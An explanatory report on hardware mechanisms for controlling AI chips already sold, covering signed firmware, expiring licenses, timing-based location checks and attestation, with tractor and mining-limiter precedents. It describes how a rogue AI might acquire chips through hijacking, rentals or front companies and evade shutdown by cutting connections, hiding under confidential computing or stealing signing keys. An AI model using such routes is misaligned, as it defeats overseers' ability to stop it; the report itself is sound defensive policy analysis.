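# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for restoring control over AI chips already sold

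## What control remains over a chip after it is sold

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a security feature, in or attached to a computer chip, that lets someone other than the chip's holder verify or limit how the chip is used. Governments and researchers have proposed such mechanisms for AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most of the proposals were meant to address smuggling or to verify agreements between states. They also bear on whether anyone could turn off chips that a manufacturer had already sold if a rogue AI were running on them. A rogue AI here means an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and runs outside their control.

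At present, whoever holds an AI chip can shut it down by cutting the power, but the manufacturer cannot do so once the chip is sold. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that there was no widely deployed technical means of stopping an unauthorized person from using an AI chip after export. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, denies in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its products contain any way to disable them remotely.

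### AI chips and the people who hold them

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or data-center GPU, multiplies large grids of numbers very fast. Nvidia's H100, the most common model in 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Even that is slow for training, in which a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) using a huge body of data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One H100 at its rated speed would take about 1,600 years to do that many. Ten thousand would take about two months, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their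 rated speed.

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that one capable open model runs on two H100s, which cloud companies rent out for $5 to $8 an hour. The most capable models may need many more chips. But a mechanism that works well against a cluster of 10,000 chips will not necessarily work against a dozen, and a dozen may be enough for a rogue AI that only wants to keep running.

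The installed stock, meaning all AI chips already sold and in use, is large and growing quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were running, assuming a chip enters service three months after sale. The total tripled during 2025. These figures measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates each model by its peak speed relative to the H100, so one of Google's newer chips counts as roughly 2.3. Nearly all of this stock runs without any enforced hardware-enabled mechanism. As Barnett notes, most of its computing power is in relatively few large data centers, which makes the chips easier to find.

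A rogue AI could get the use of chips in four ways:

- It stays on its developer's machines and goes on running there against the developer's wishes.
- It hijacks someone else's machines, breaking in and copying itself across.
- It rents machines from a cloud company, as a paying customer.
- It buys chips, through people acting for it or through front companies.

The routes differ in who can shut off the chips. On the first, it is often not the developer. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use chips rented from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. On the second, it is a victim who may not know that anything is wrong. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* adds that after enough copying there is "no single off switch". Cloud companies routinely suspend customers' accounts, but they first have to recognize which customer to suspend. Buying is the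 route on which the person who can shut off the chips may be on the AI's side. CNAS estimates that setting up a shell company to act as a front costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days.

### What the seller keeps

The buyer of a chip controls its power supply, physical access to it, and its network connections. The manufacturer keeps a secret number, the signing key, which most of the proposed mechanisms rely on. Every AI chip needs firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs it, and a modern chip accepts only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 at the factory for this purpose, so the chip's owner cannot install firmware that Nvidia has not signed.

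A simplified example based on the widely used RSA scheme shows how this works. Suppose the manufacturer's secret signing key is 7, and every chip carries the public numbers 3 and 33. The manufacturer first reduces the firmware file to a short number, its fingerprint, which in this example is 4. To sign the file, the manufacturer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The chip receives the file and the signature. It cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4, which matches the fingerprint, so it starts. If someone edits the file and its fingerprint becomes 5, the old signature still yields 4, and the chip does not start. The edited file would need the signature 14, and computing that requires the 7. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the 7 from the 33, but real keys are far too long for that.

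A firmware update is a new file with a new signature. The signature proves who issued the file but not when, so an owner who disliked an update could reload the older version, whose signature is still valid. Manufacturers guard against this with rollback protection, a counter inside the chip that can only go up and that sets the oldest version the chip will accept. On a chip already sold, this protection starts only when the owner installs an update that raises the counter. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, suggests that governments compel owners to install such an update, or that owners who decline lose their warranty or their easy approval for future purchases. In either case, the manufacturer can write the update but cannot install it if the owner refuses.

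Permissions have the same weakness as firmware. A chip might work only while it has a signed permission, or usage license, from an authorizer, meaning the company, regulator or group of states that issues licenses and can decline to renew them. The chip's holder could record one license and reuse it forever. To prevent this, the chip can draw a nonce, a random number used only once, and require a license signed for that number. With the same toy key as before, the chip draws 8 and sends it to the authorizer, which replies with 2, the remainder when 8 to the 7th power is divided by 33. The chip cubes the 2, gets 8, and keeps working. If it draws 9 next time, the old license fails because 2 cubed is still 8. A real nonce would be up to 39 digits long. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calculates that even after 36 trillion earlier licenses, the chance of a new nonce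 matching an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

### Reporting, refusing and enforcing

With these parts a designer can build mechanisms that do quite different jobs, and proposals often run them together under one name.

Some mechanisms only report on a chip and don't stop it from running. In remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it is running, and someone elsewhere checks the signature. Location verification similarly reports where the chip is. Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will require non-US "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) to use it so that the US Commerce Department can audit where the products are. If a report is alarming or never arrives, a person still has to act.

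Other mechanisms block the chip from working without permission. The main example is the expiring license. It has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock features of a processor they already have. The block can also be partial, as in a design from the research organization RAND, described by Ansari, in which a chip whose license has lapsed drops to 1% of its performance. This approach is attractive because the chip only has to count and does not need to identify what it is computing.

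Enforcing a rule about what a chip is used for is harder, because the chip or a device next to it has to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives as examples a ban on training across more than 16 chips and a rule allowing only models approved by an international authority. Ansari notes that software can already identify AI training among other computing with about 95% accuracy. But that figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such software against users who disguise their work, which is the case that matters for a rogue AI.

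A mechanism that restricts chips can be changed into one that only reports on them, and the reverse is also possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how an authorizer could run a licensing system that shows it which chips request licenses but gives it no power to deny them. O'Gara and colleagues describe the opposite change, in which a location report triggers a lock on any chip found in a prohibited place. Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari sorts by readiness, those available now mostly monitor chips or rely on administrative measures such as export controls and account suspensions. Hardware off-switches are still at the research stage.

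### Permission that runs out

A holder who wants to keep a chip running can defeat an off-switch that relies on a stop signal, because the chip receives messages only through the network the holder provides. The holder can unplug the cable, filter the traffic, or put the machine in a shielded room. Petrie concludes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. He proposes a deadman's switch instead. The chip starts with an allowance of zero, gains some with each valid license, uses it up as it computes, and halts when none is left. Disconnecting the chip then prevents the holder from renewing the allowance.

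A broken connection lets a rogue AI keep running if control depends on a stop signal, but if chips need expiring licenses, it eventually stops all of them, including a hospital's. Petrie would make licenses last for days so that operators have time to restore contact, and would let people carry nonces and licenses on storage devices if the network stays down. A longer license gives honest owners more time to reconnect, but it also lets a rogue AI run longer after the authorizer has decided to stop it.

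The authorizer's key also becomes a valuable target. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licenses, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable every chip that depended on it. Petrie recommends keeping scattered backups to guard against destruction and requiring several independent parties to sign together to guard against theft. An AI able to break into computer networks could plausibly steal the key, so control over sold chips depends partly on the authorizer's own security.

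### Old chips and new ones

Whether any of this can reach the installed stock depends on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | What it does | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Reports | Works on some, including the H100 |
| Location verification by timing replies | Reports | Possible through software |
| Expiring license in firmware | Refuses | Possible if the chip has the right security features and the owner installs the update |
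| Limits on workloads in firmware | Enforces | Possible in principle, hard to make robust |
| Off-switch circuits spread through the chip | Refuses | Needs new silicon |
| Sealed module that checks the chip's work | Reports and enforces | Needs newly made hardware |

The H100 seems to meet the requirements for the firmware license. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documents that it has both the signature check at start-up and the rollback protection, though it is unclear how much secure memory is left for recording used licenses. He thought the firmware license could be deployed within a year and a hardware version in two to four years. Ansari cites a slower estimate for meters built into the chip, with 18 months to four years of development and then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates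 two to five years for a mechanism that approves individual workloads.

Firmware is quicker to deploy and easier to repair, since a manufacturer can fix some firmware flaws with another update, while a flaw in the silicon usually stays until somebody replaces the chip. Firmware is also weaker against a person with tools and physical access. Petrie accepts this weakness, arguing that delicate physical attacks would be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. That difficulty is a better defense against a smuggler than against an AI that needs very few chips.

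O'Gara and colleagues stress that the longer action is delayed, the more chips manufacturers sell without mechanisms, so measures that can reach existing chips are especially valuable. How much the old chips matter depends on the threat. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept tripling every year, chips sold by the end of 2025 would make up only a ninth of it two years later, and would be of little use to a state trying to keep up with the frontier. But they would still equal as many as 20 million H100s, minus any that had worn out, and each could run any model that fits in its memory.

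## Two earlier locks on sold machines: stolen tractors and mining limits on graphics cards

Farm machines and graphics cards have both had limits that took effect after they left the seller's possession, and in both cases some of the people who had them worked to get around the limits. The graphics cards are more similar to AI chips, since Nvidia makes both and protects both with signed software.

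### The Melitopol tractors

Russian forces occupied the southern Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022. Over the following weeks, soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership there owned by a company called Agrotek. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that the soldiers first took two combine harvesters costing $300,000 each, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Some went to a nearby village and others by road to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. CNN's contact in Melitopol said that when the harvesters reached Chechnya, the thieves could not turn them on because someone had locked them remotely.

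Most later accounts repeat CNN's, which relied on one source for the claim that the machines were locked and withheld that person's name for their safety. The German broadcaster DW added some support, reporting that the dealer had posted about the thefts on Facebook and that Väderstad, the Swedish maker of some of the machines, had commented that they had been remotely locked. It is less clear how many machines stopped working. Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, wrote only that "some of the equipment" did, and the big manufacturers did not answer his questions. It is also unclear who sent the command. The Washington Times (2022) and the trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) credited the dealership, while The Drive (2022) noted that the reports it had seen did not name anyone.

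None of these accounts explains the lock in technical detail, but its general workings are known. John Deere's *What is JDLink?* advertises the company's JDLink system for tracking a fleet and helping to recover stolen equipment. The system sends its data over the cellular network, according to *Stay Connected to What Counts*, a Deere flyer about its engines. DW adds that the stolen machines had GPS, a geofence (a virtual boundary on the map) and anti-theft devices that someone had activated remotely. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), an article in the security magazine CSO, traces the lock to VIN-locking, a practice that began in the car industry and is named after the vehicle identification number. VIN-locking allows only authorized technicians to enter the codes needed to work on a machine's internal network. If that is right, the thieves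 could not have had just any mechanic unlock a harvester.

This kind of lock works only while the machine has a connection. The stolen machines were evidently still reporting their position, since people in Ukraine tracked them to the Chechen village of Zakhan Yurt, and a lock command could presumably reach them over the same link. Petrie considers this kind of stop signal unreliable for AI chips because a holder can cut the network connection. It seems to have worked on the harvesters because the thieves did not expect it. If they had disconnected the antennas in Melitopol, they might have been able to keep using the machines.

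The lock also depended on the people who could open it refusing to help the thieves. John Deere suspended shipments to Russia after the invasion and did not renew its dealers' contracts there in November 2022, so the thieves had little prospect of official help. CNN's contact said that they seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection, and that the harvesters would bring in some money even if sold for spare parts. Cracked Deere software was also already in circulation, and American farmers had been buying it from Ukraine for their own repairs. In early May 2022 the machines were reportedly sitting on a farm near Grozny. Whether the consultants succeeded is unknown, so the reports show only that the lock was still holding then, against people who had not prepared for it.

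The same lock worries farmers who bought their tractors legally. Cory Doctorow, a writer and activist quoted by CSO, thinks Deere's security is poor and argued that even moderately skilled hackers could get the tool that disabled the stolen machines. John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, thought attackers would have to break into one of the big manufacturers and then go farm by farm, which would be a slow way to harm a country's agriculture. On the whole, he was glad that owners could find and disable stolen equipment.

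### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia's mining limit, unlike the lock on the stolen harvesters in Chechnya, applied to graphics cards that people had bought legally. These cards draw the images in video games, but they are also good at mining, in which computers make enormous numbers of guesses at a puzzle and earn new cryptocurrency roughly in proportion to how many they make. Miners call guesses per second the hash rate. In the winter of 2020–21, so many people were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers struggled to find cards to buy.

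Nvidia responded by limiting mining on a new card, the RTX 3060. According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's driver, the software through which a computer operates it, would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by around 50 percent. The company wanted gamers to get the card, and it offered miners a separate line of processors with no display outputs. The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25, 2021, at a list price of $329. Nvidia assured the press that the limit was "not just a driver thing" and involved a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*.

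About two weeks later, Nvidia undid the limit by accident. It released driver 470.05 to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows test program, and the driver let the card mine at nearly full speed. Notebookcheck reported 25 million guesses a second with the limit and 45 to 50 million without it. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies remained freely available.

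Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained why withdrawing the driver did not help. The card checks drivers for Nvidia's signature, which this one had. It also had no expiry date, so miners could use it indefinitely. A driver that stopped working after a few weeks, as a usage license is meant to, would have limited the damage. A rollback counter would have helped only if miners had installed a later update, and they had good reason not to.

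The mistake removed only part of the limit. The driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some other checks still worked. One measured the width of the connection between the card and the rest of the computer, which matters because miners often attach many cards to one machine through narrow connections. Smith still called the affair an example of software security being only as strong as its weakest link, in this case the team that wrote the drivers.

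Miners could get around the limiter without disabling it. It detected the mining algorithm that Ethereum used, so an owner could switch to a currency with a different algorithm. Legit Reviews' *EVGA GeForce RTX 3060 Black Video Card Review* found that the limited card could earn about $3.30 a day before expenses by mining Ravencoin. In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to three faster models, the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080, which it had at first sold without one. Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* said that the company would label the new cards "Lite Hash Rate" and that the change did not apply to cards already purchased. Miners could therefore still look for older cards without the limiter.

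### How the limit came off

A mining program partly defeated the extended limit in less than three months. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021), dated August 15, reported that the program had raised limited cards from 50 percent of their full mining speed to between 68 and 70 percent. Liu, in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*, noted that the program worked with Nvidia's latest drivers on both Windows and Linux, so miners did not need to keep an old driver and industrial miners could use it too. An RTX 3060 Ti that made about 60 million guesses a second without the limit, and about half that with it, could now make 41 million.

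On May 7, 2022, the company NiceHash announced that its mining software had removed the limit completely, for "millions of people worldwide" according to the post reproduced by The Cryptonomist. NiceHash did not disclose its method, and Mann supposed in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* that it wanted to make a fix harder. A second firm, Kryptex, announced a similar unlock almost immediately.

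Outside tests partly confirmed NiceHash's claim. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* cites one in which an RTX 3080 Ti made 117 million guesses a second, up from 85 to 88 million, although some owners of other cards saw no improvement. The first release did not work on two newer cards that had a third version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash soon had those cards running at 90 percent of full speed.

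Much of this effort was for money. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit earned around $5 a day in profit in March 2021, enough to pay back its list price in a little over two months. Since the limit halved the card's mining speed, removing it was worth at least about $2.50 a day per card, or $2,500 a day to a miner with a thousand cards. NiceHash advertised its unlock as a way to earn "more profits than any other mining software", according to an announcement quoted by Wccftech. Each owner gained little, but once one programmer found a way around the limit, every owner of the same model could download it.

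The incentive to break a lock would be larger with AI chips. Based on cloud rental prices for a pair of H100s, each chip rents for $60 to $96 a day. If a lapsed license cut a chip to 1 percent of its performance, as in the RAND design, breaking the lock would make the chip a hundred times faster, whereas the miners were trying to double their speed. But far fewer people hold AI chips than gaming cards, and many of the holders are large companies that would risk a lot by breaking a lock, so fewer people would probably try. The mining case doesn't show whether the larger incentive would matter more than the smaller number of people trying.

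The limiter did partly work. Most limited cards mined at reduced speed for almost a year, and the full unlock came only about four months before Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022. None of the reports measured whether the limiter got more cards to gamers. Nvidia dropped it in October 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the newest driver no longer contained it, though the release notes did not mention the change, and suggested that the company wanted to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* questioned this explanation, because the RTX 3080 Ti it tested on a sister currency sped up from 75 million to 103 million guesses a second and still came nowhere near a profit. A lock meant to stop a rogue AI would have to hold for as long as the chips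 still run, while Nvidia's only had to last through a boom in one currency.

### The stolen certificates

Nvidia's limiter relied on signatures, which are secure only while the signing key stays secret. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems and claimed to have taken a terabyte of files, including source code for drivers. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), Nvidia confirmed the loss of "employee passwords and some Nvidia proprietary information" but not the amount. The group gave Nvidia until March 4 to meet its demands and published two of the company's old code-signing certificates.

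A software publisher signs programs with a code-signing certificate, much as Nvidia signs its firmware. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) explains that computers trust the certificate because a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for publishers' identities, has signed it. Anyone who has Nvidia's certificate and its secret key can sign any file as Nvidia.

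Within days of the leak, people were signing their own programs with a stolen Nvidia certificate. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) reported that at least two such programs, signed that week, had turned up in VirusTotal, a database of malware samples. Both stolen certificates had expired, one of them in 2014, but Microsoft's rules let Windows run drivers signed with certain certificates issued before July 29, 2015, even if they have expired, and the one that expired in 2014 qualified. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) expected Microsoft to add both certificates to its revocation list, after which Windows would refuse them.

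The forged files kept circulating. MalwareBazaar, a public malware database, has a detection rule for programs signed with the leaked certificate. The rule first matched a file on March 7, 2022, and by March 19, 2026, it had matched 45 files. This count does not show how many computers the files infected.

The stolen certificates authenticated Windows software. Different keys sign the firmware that Nvidia's chips check when they start, and reports on the theft do not mention those keys. If somebody did steal a firmware key, or the key an authorizer uses to sign usage licenses, the repair would be harder than it was for Windows. Microsoft can send a new revocation list to any computer that accepts its updates, and most owners want to be rid of malware. A chip with the old public key built in would keep accepting the thief's signatures until its holder installed an update, and a holder who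 was using the stolen key would not want to install one.

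## Checking where a chip is by timing its replies

Location verification checks that a chip is at the location given in its export approval. The chip only has to answer a message, whereas the locks on the tractors and graphics cards limited what the machines could do. Export officials want this check because chips can disappear after a legal sale. Smugglers usually import them through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

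IAPS recommends locating a chip by timing its replies to messages. No message travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be close to the sender. GPS works poorly for this because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center. They can also be faked, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites researchers who did so for about $200.

### From milliseconds to kilometers

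The check needs a landmark, meaning a server at a known place. It runs in five steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce, a one-time random number, and starts a clock.
2. The computer that houses the chip receives the nonce and hands it over, because most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves.
3. The chip signs the nonce with a secret key that no other chip has, and the computer sends the signature back.
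4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
5. The landmark converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The elapsed time covers the trip out and the trip back, so each millisecond allows a distance of at most 100 km. A chip that replies in 3 milliseconds is therefore no more than 300 km away. It may be closer, because the elapsed time also includes signing the reply. If signing took 1 of the 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km, but the landmark's measurement shows only that it is within 300 km. Only the landmark's clock is used, so the holder gains nothing by tampering with a clock in the chip.

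Suppose a company declares that a chip is in a data center near Singapore, and a landmark in the city gives the chip 5 milliseconds to reply. The chip must be within 500 km to meet that deadline, which should be easy from across town. If the chip is actually in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the signal needs 13 milliseconds in each direction, so no reply can arrive over fiber in less than about 26. Even with the best network equipment, a smuggler would miss the deadline by about 21 milliseconds. But a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, could pass, so the test can rule out China without confirming the declared address.

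A slow reply shows very little about where a chip is, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500. It also found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than messages between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. At 100 km per millisecond, a reply that takes 356 milliseconds could have come from anywhere on Earth.

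The landmark therefore has to be close to where the chip should be. IAPS illustrates this with a landmark in Osaka and ping times from real data centers, multiplying each one-way time in milliseconds by 200 km to get the chip's maximum distance. A chip in Tokyo reaches Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds, so it is at most 933 km away and cannot be in China. A chip that a Japanese company has resold to a buyer in Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which puts it within 4,848 km, although the real distance is about 1,400 km. That time is too long to confirm that the chip is in Japan, which IAPS would treat as a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the chip is in Shanghai.

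A busy network can delay a reply, so the servers should measure repeatedly. An unsigned proposal, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that each server take about 20 measurements in a row and keep only the fastest. The proposal would flag a chip only if suspicious readings persisted for hours or days. The chip's owner also has to cooperate, since an ordinary firewall blocks the servers' messages.

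### Relays, private lines and copied keys

The smuggler in Shenzhen might leave an ordinary computer at the declared address in Singapore to handle the landmark's messages. The nonce reaches this computer almost at once, but the computer cannot sign it because the key is inside the chip in Shenzhen. It has to forward the nonce there and wait for the signature to come back, which takes the same 26 milliseconds and a little more. The smuggler also cannot have the chip sign answers in advance, because nobody knows the next nonce until the landmark sends it.

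A chip's holder can easily delay its replies. This does not help if the chip must answer quickly to pass, but it does help if the verifier estimates the chip's location by combining its distances from several landmarks. The holder can then move the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. In a 2010 experiment that IAPS cites, researchers shifted estimated locations by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Delaying every reply equally instead enlarges the area where the chip could be. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that an area covering most of the globe would itself look suspicious.

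Speeding up replies is harder, but it can fool a verifier that uses too tight a distance limit. Ordinary internet traffic is much slower than light in fiber, so engineers can calibrate the landmarks against each other and use a tighter rule. If they allow only 50 km for each millisecond, a reply in 4 milliseconds seems to put the chip within 200 km, but a chip on a direct private line could be 400 km away. IAPS roughly estimates that telecom companies lease unused cable, known as dark fiber, for $100 to $1,500 a mile each month. A line from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad to Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

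The strict limit of 100 km per millisecond is safe against private fiber, but not quite against radio or laser links, whose signals travel at nearly the full speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. Such a link could cut the shortest possible reply time between Shenzhen and Singapore from 26 milliseconds to about 17, which is still far too slow for a 5-millisecond deadline. A verifier could rule this out by allowing 150 km per millisecond, but IAPS expects that many chips that are where they should be, perhaps more than half, would then fail the check. The choice of limit matters most near borders. Kaliningrad and Gdańsk are only about 1 millisecond apart, so even a very small margin of error can hide a move from one to the other.

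An attacker could also target the landmarks. IAPS cites work in which an attacker who controlled a third of them moved a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside the suspected country would give the most precise readings but would also be the easiest for that country's agents to reach.

Someone who copied the chip's secret key could defeat the timing check by moving the chip and leaving behind a decoy that has the key, as *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes. In the Singapore example, a cheap computer with the copied key would sign each nonce within a millisecond or so, while the chip went on working in Shenzhen. The landmark's calculation would be correct, but it would apply to the decoy instead of the chip.

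The timing test depends on the key never leaving the chip. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel think that an attacker with laboratory equipment might still extract it. Each chip has its own key, so the attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip, which would hinder a large smuggler more than someone hiding only a dozen.

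The key does defeat cruder tricks, such as showing inspectors a replica, because a replica cannot sign a nonce. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China and showed inspectors replicas that did not work but had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on them.

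Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences left over from manufacturing instead of by a key. Their program makes the parts of a chip race one another to read a counter, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly from one chip to the next. In a test on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a signal's round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen takes less than 1 percent of that. If the landmark timed the whole run, a holder who made the program 1 percent faster could hide all of that travel time. Tee and Happel acknowledge that someone might speed up the program, and they have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

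### Remote attestation

A chip can use the same key to sign the firmware reports that remote attestation relies on. Cloud customers use these reports alongside confidential computing, which encrypts their work so that the company running the machine cannot read it. Nvidia says the H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing.

Before the sale, the manufacturer places a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts, it measures its firmware and settings by reducing them to short fingerprints like those that protect firmware files. When someone asks for a report, the chip signs these fingerprints. The checker uses the manufacturer's signature to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip, then uses the chip's signature to confirm that nobody has altered the report. It then compares the fingerprints with those the manufacturer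 has published for approved firmware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a fuller arrangement in which the computer's main processor signs a similar report on the software it loaded at launch.

Nvidia runs a service that checks its chips' reports, and Intel (2026) offers one that checks H100s and the newer B200s together with the main processor. A regulator could in principle run its own service, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates to know which keys are genuine.

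Attestation does not show what the work is for. An H100 that reads X-rays for a hospital and an H100 that runs a copy of a rogue AI would return the same fingerprints if both had approved firmware. A report on the software in the main processor can reveal more, such as which program the machine loaded to run AI models. But thousands of customers use the same few programs, and the report does not reveal what they ask the models to do.

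Confidential computing can make a rogue AI harder to notice. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains that the technology encrypts the model's weights, the prompts and the generated text from the main processor to the chip's memory, with keys the operator never has. A rogue AI that rented such a machine could use attestation to confirm that the cloud company could not watch its work.

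Attestation is also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. Researchers published several attacks on confidential computing in 2025 and 2026 that rely on such access, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the version in AMD's processors, lists two of them. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), one attack obtained a key that attestation by Intel's processors depends on. Someone with such a key could sign genuine-looking reports for a machine that lacks the protections. The Intel key belonged to the main processor, so the attack does not show that anyone can extract the key that the timing test needs, which is in the Nvidia AI chip.

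The manufacturers' response has been limited. AMD introduced fixes for some aspects of the problem, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, but the industry mostly regards attacks on the hardware itself as outside what confidential computing promises to prevent. *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud ‘provenance checks’*, a post by the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots, concludes that customers have to trust whoever hosts the machine. Tee and Happel, citing an Nvidia white paper, write that the company did not design its version of confidential computing to resist advanced physical attacks. This limit is sensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and worries mainly about hackers, but not for export control, where the holder of the machine is the suspect.

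### The H100 demonstration and the price of a network

Transformer reports that engineers have successfully run the timing check on existing chips, Nvidia H100s, using Google cloud servers as landmarks. A verifier might therefore be able to rent a network of landmarks instead of building one. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary".

Tests on other chips give a better idea of the method's accuracy. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented machines from cloud providers and checked the machines' locations without using Nvidia's keys. They first timed messages from a rented machine, supposedly in Sofia, to 30 fixed points on the internet. The timing to the closest point showed only that the machine was within 3,168 km of it. Together, the timings ruled out New York, Tokyo and several other distant cities, but they fit both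 Sofia and Reykjavik.

Alpay and Alpay then used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices, to time messages to a rented B200. Of the 169 devices that responded, one reported an impossibly fast time, evidently because its owner had registered it in the wrong place. Timings from the other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which alone showed that the machine was within 79 km of it. For an older chip with no device so close by, the same method was accurate to 270 km.

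Published estimates of accuracy differ widely, probably because the density of landmarks varies. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km. The unsigned proposal cites two experiments that achieved about 100 km, one with 80 landmarks in Europe and another with 450 in the United States. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill of that name, gives about 50 miles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the precision as relatively low, which is fair if the aim is to find a particular building. Any of these figures except 1,000 km would usually be accurate enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen.

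IAPS's cost estimates have risen. In 2024 it thought that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Its later estimate, reported by Transformer, is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, up from $2,000 to $6,500. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the range that Avellar and Grunewald give, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. Even $12.5 million a year is less than a dollar for each H100 equivalent in service at the end of 2025.

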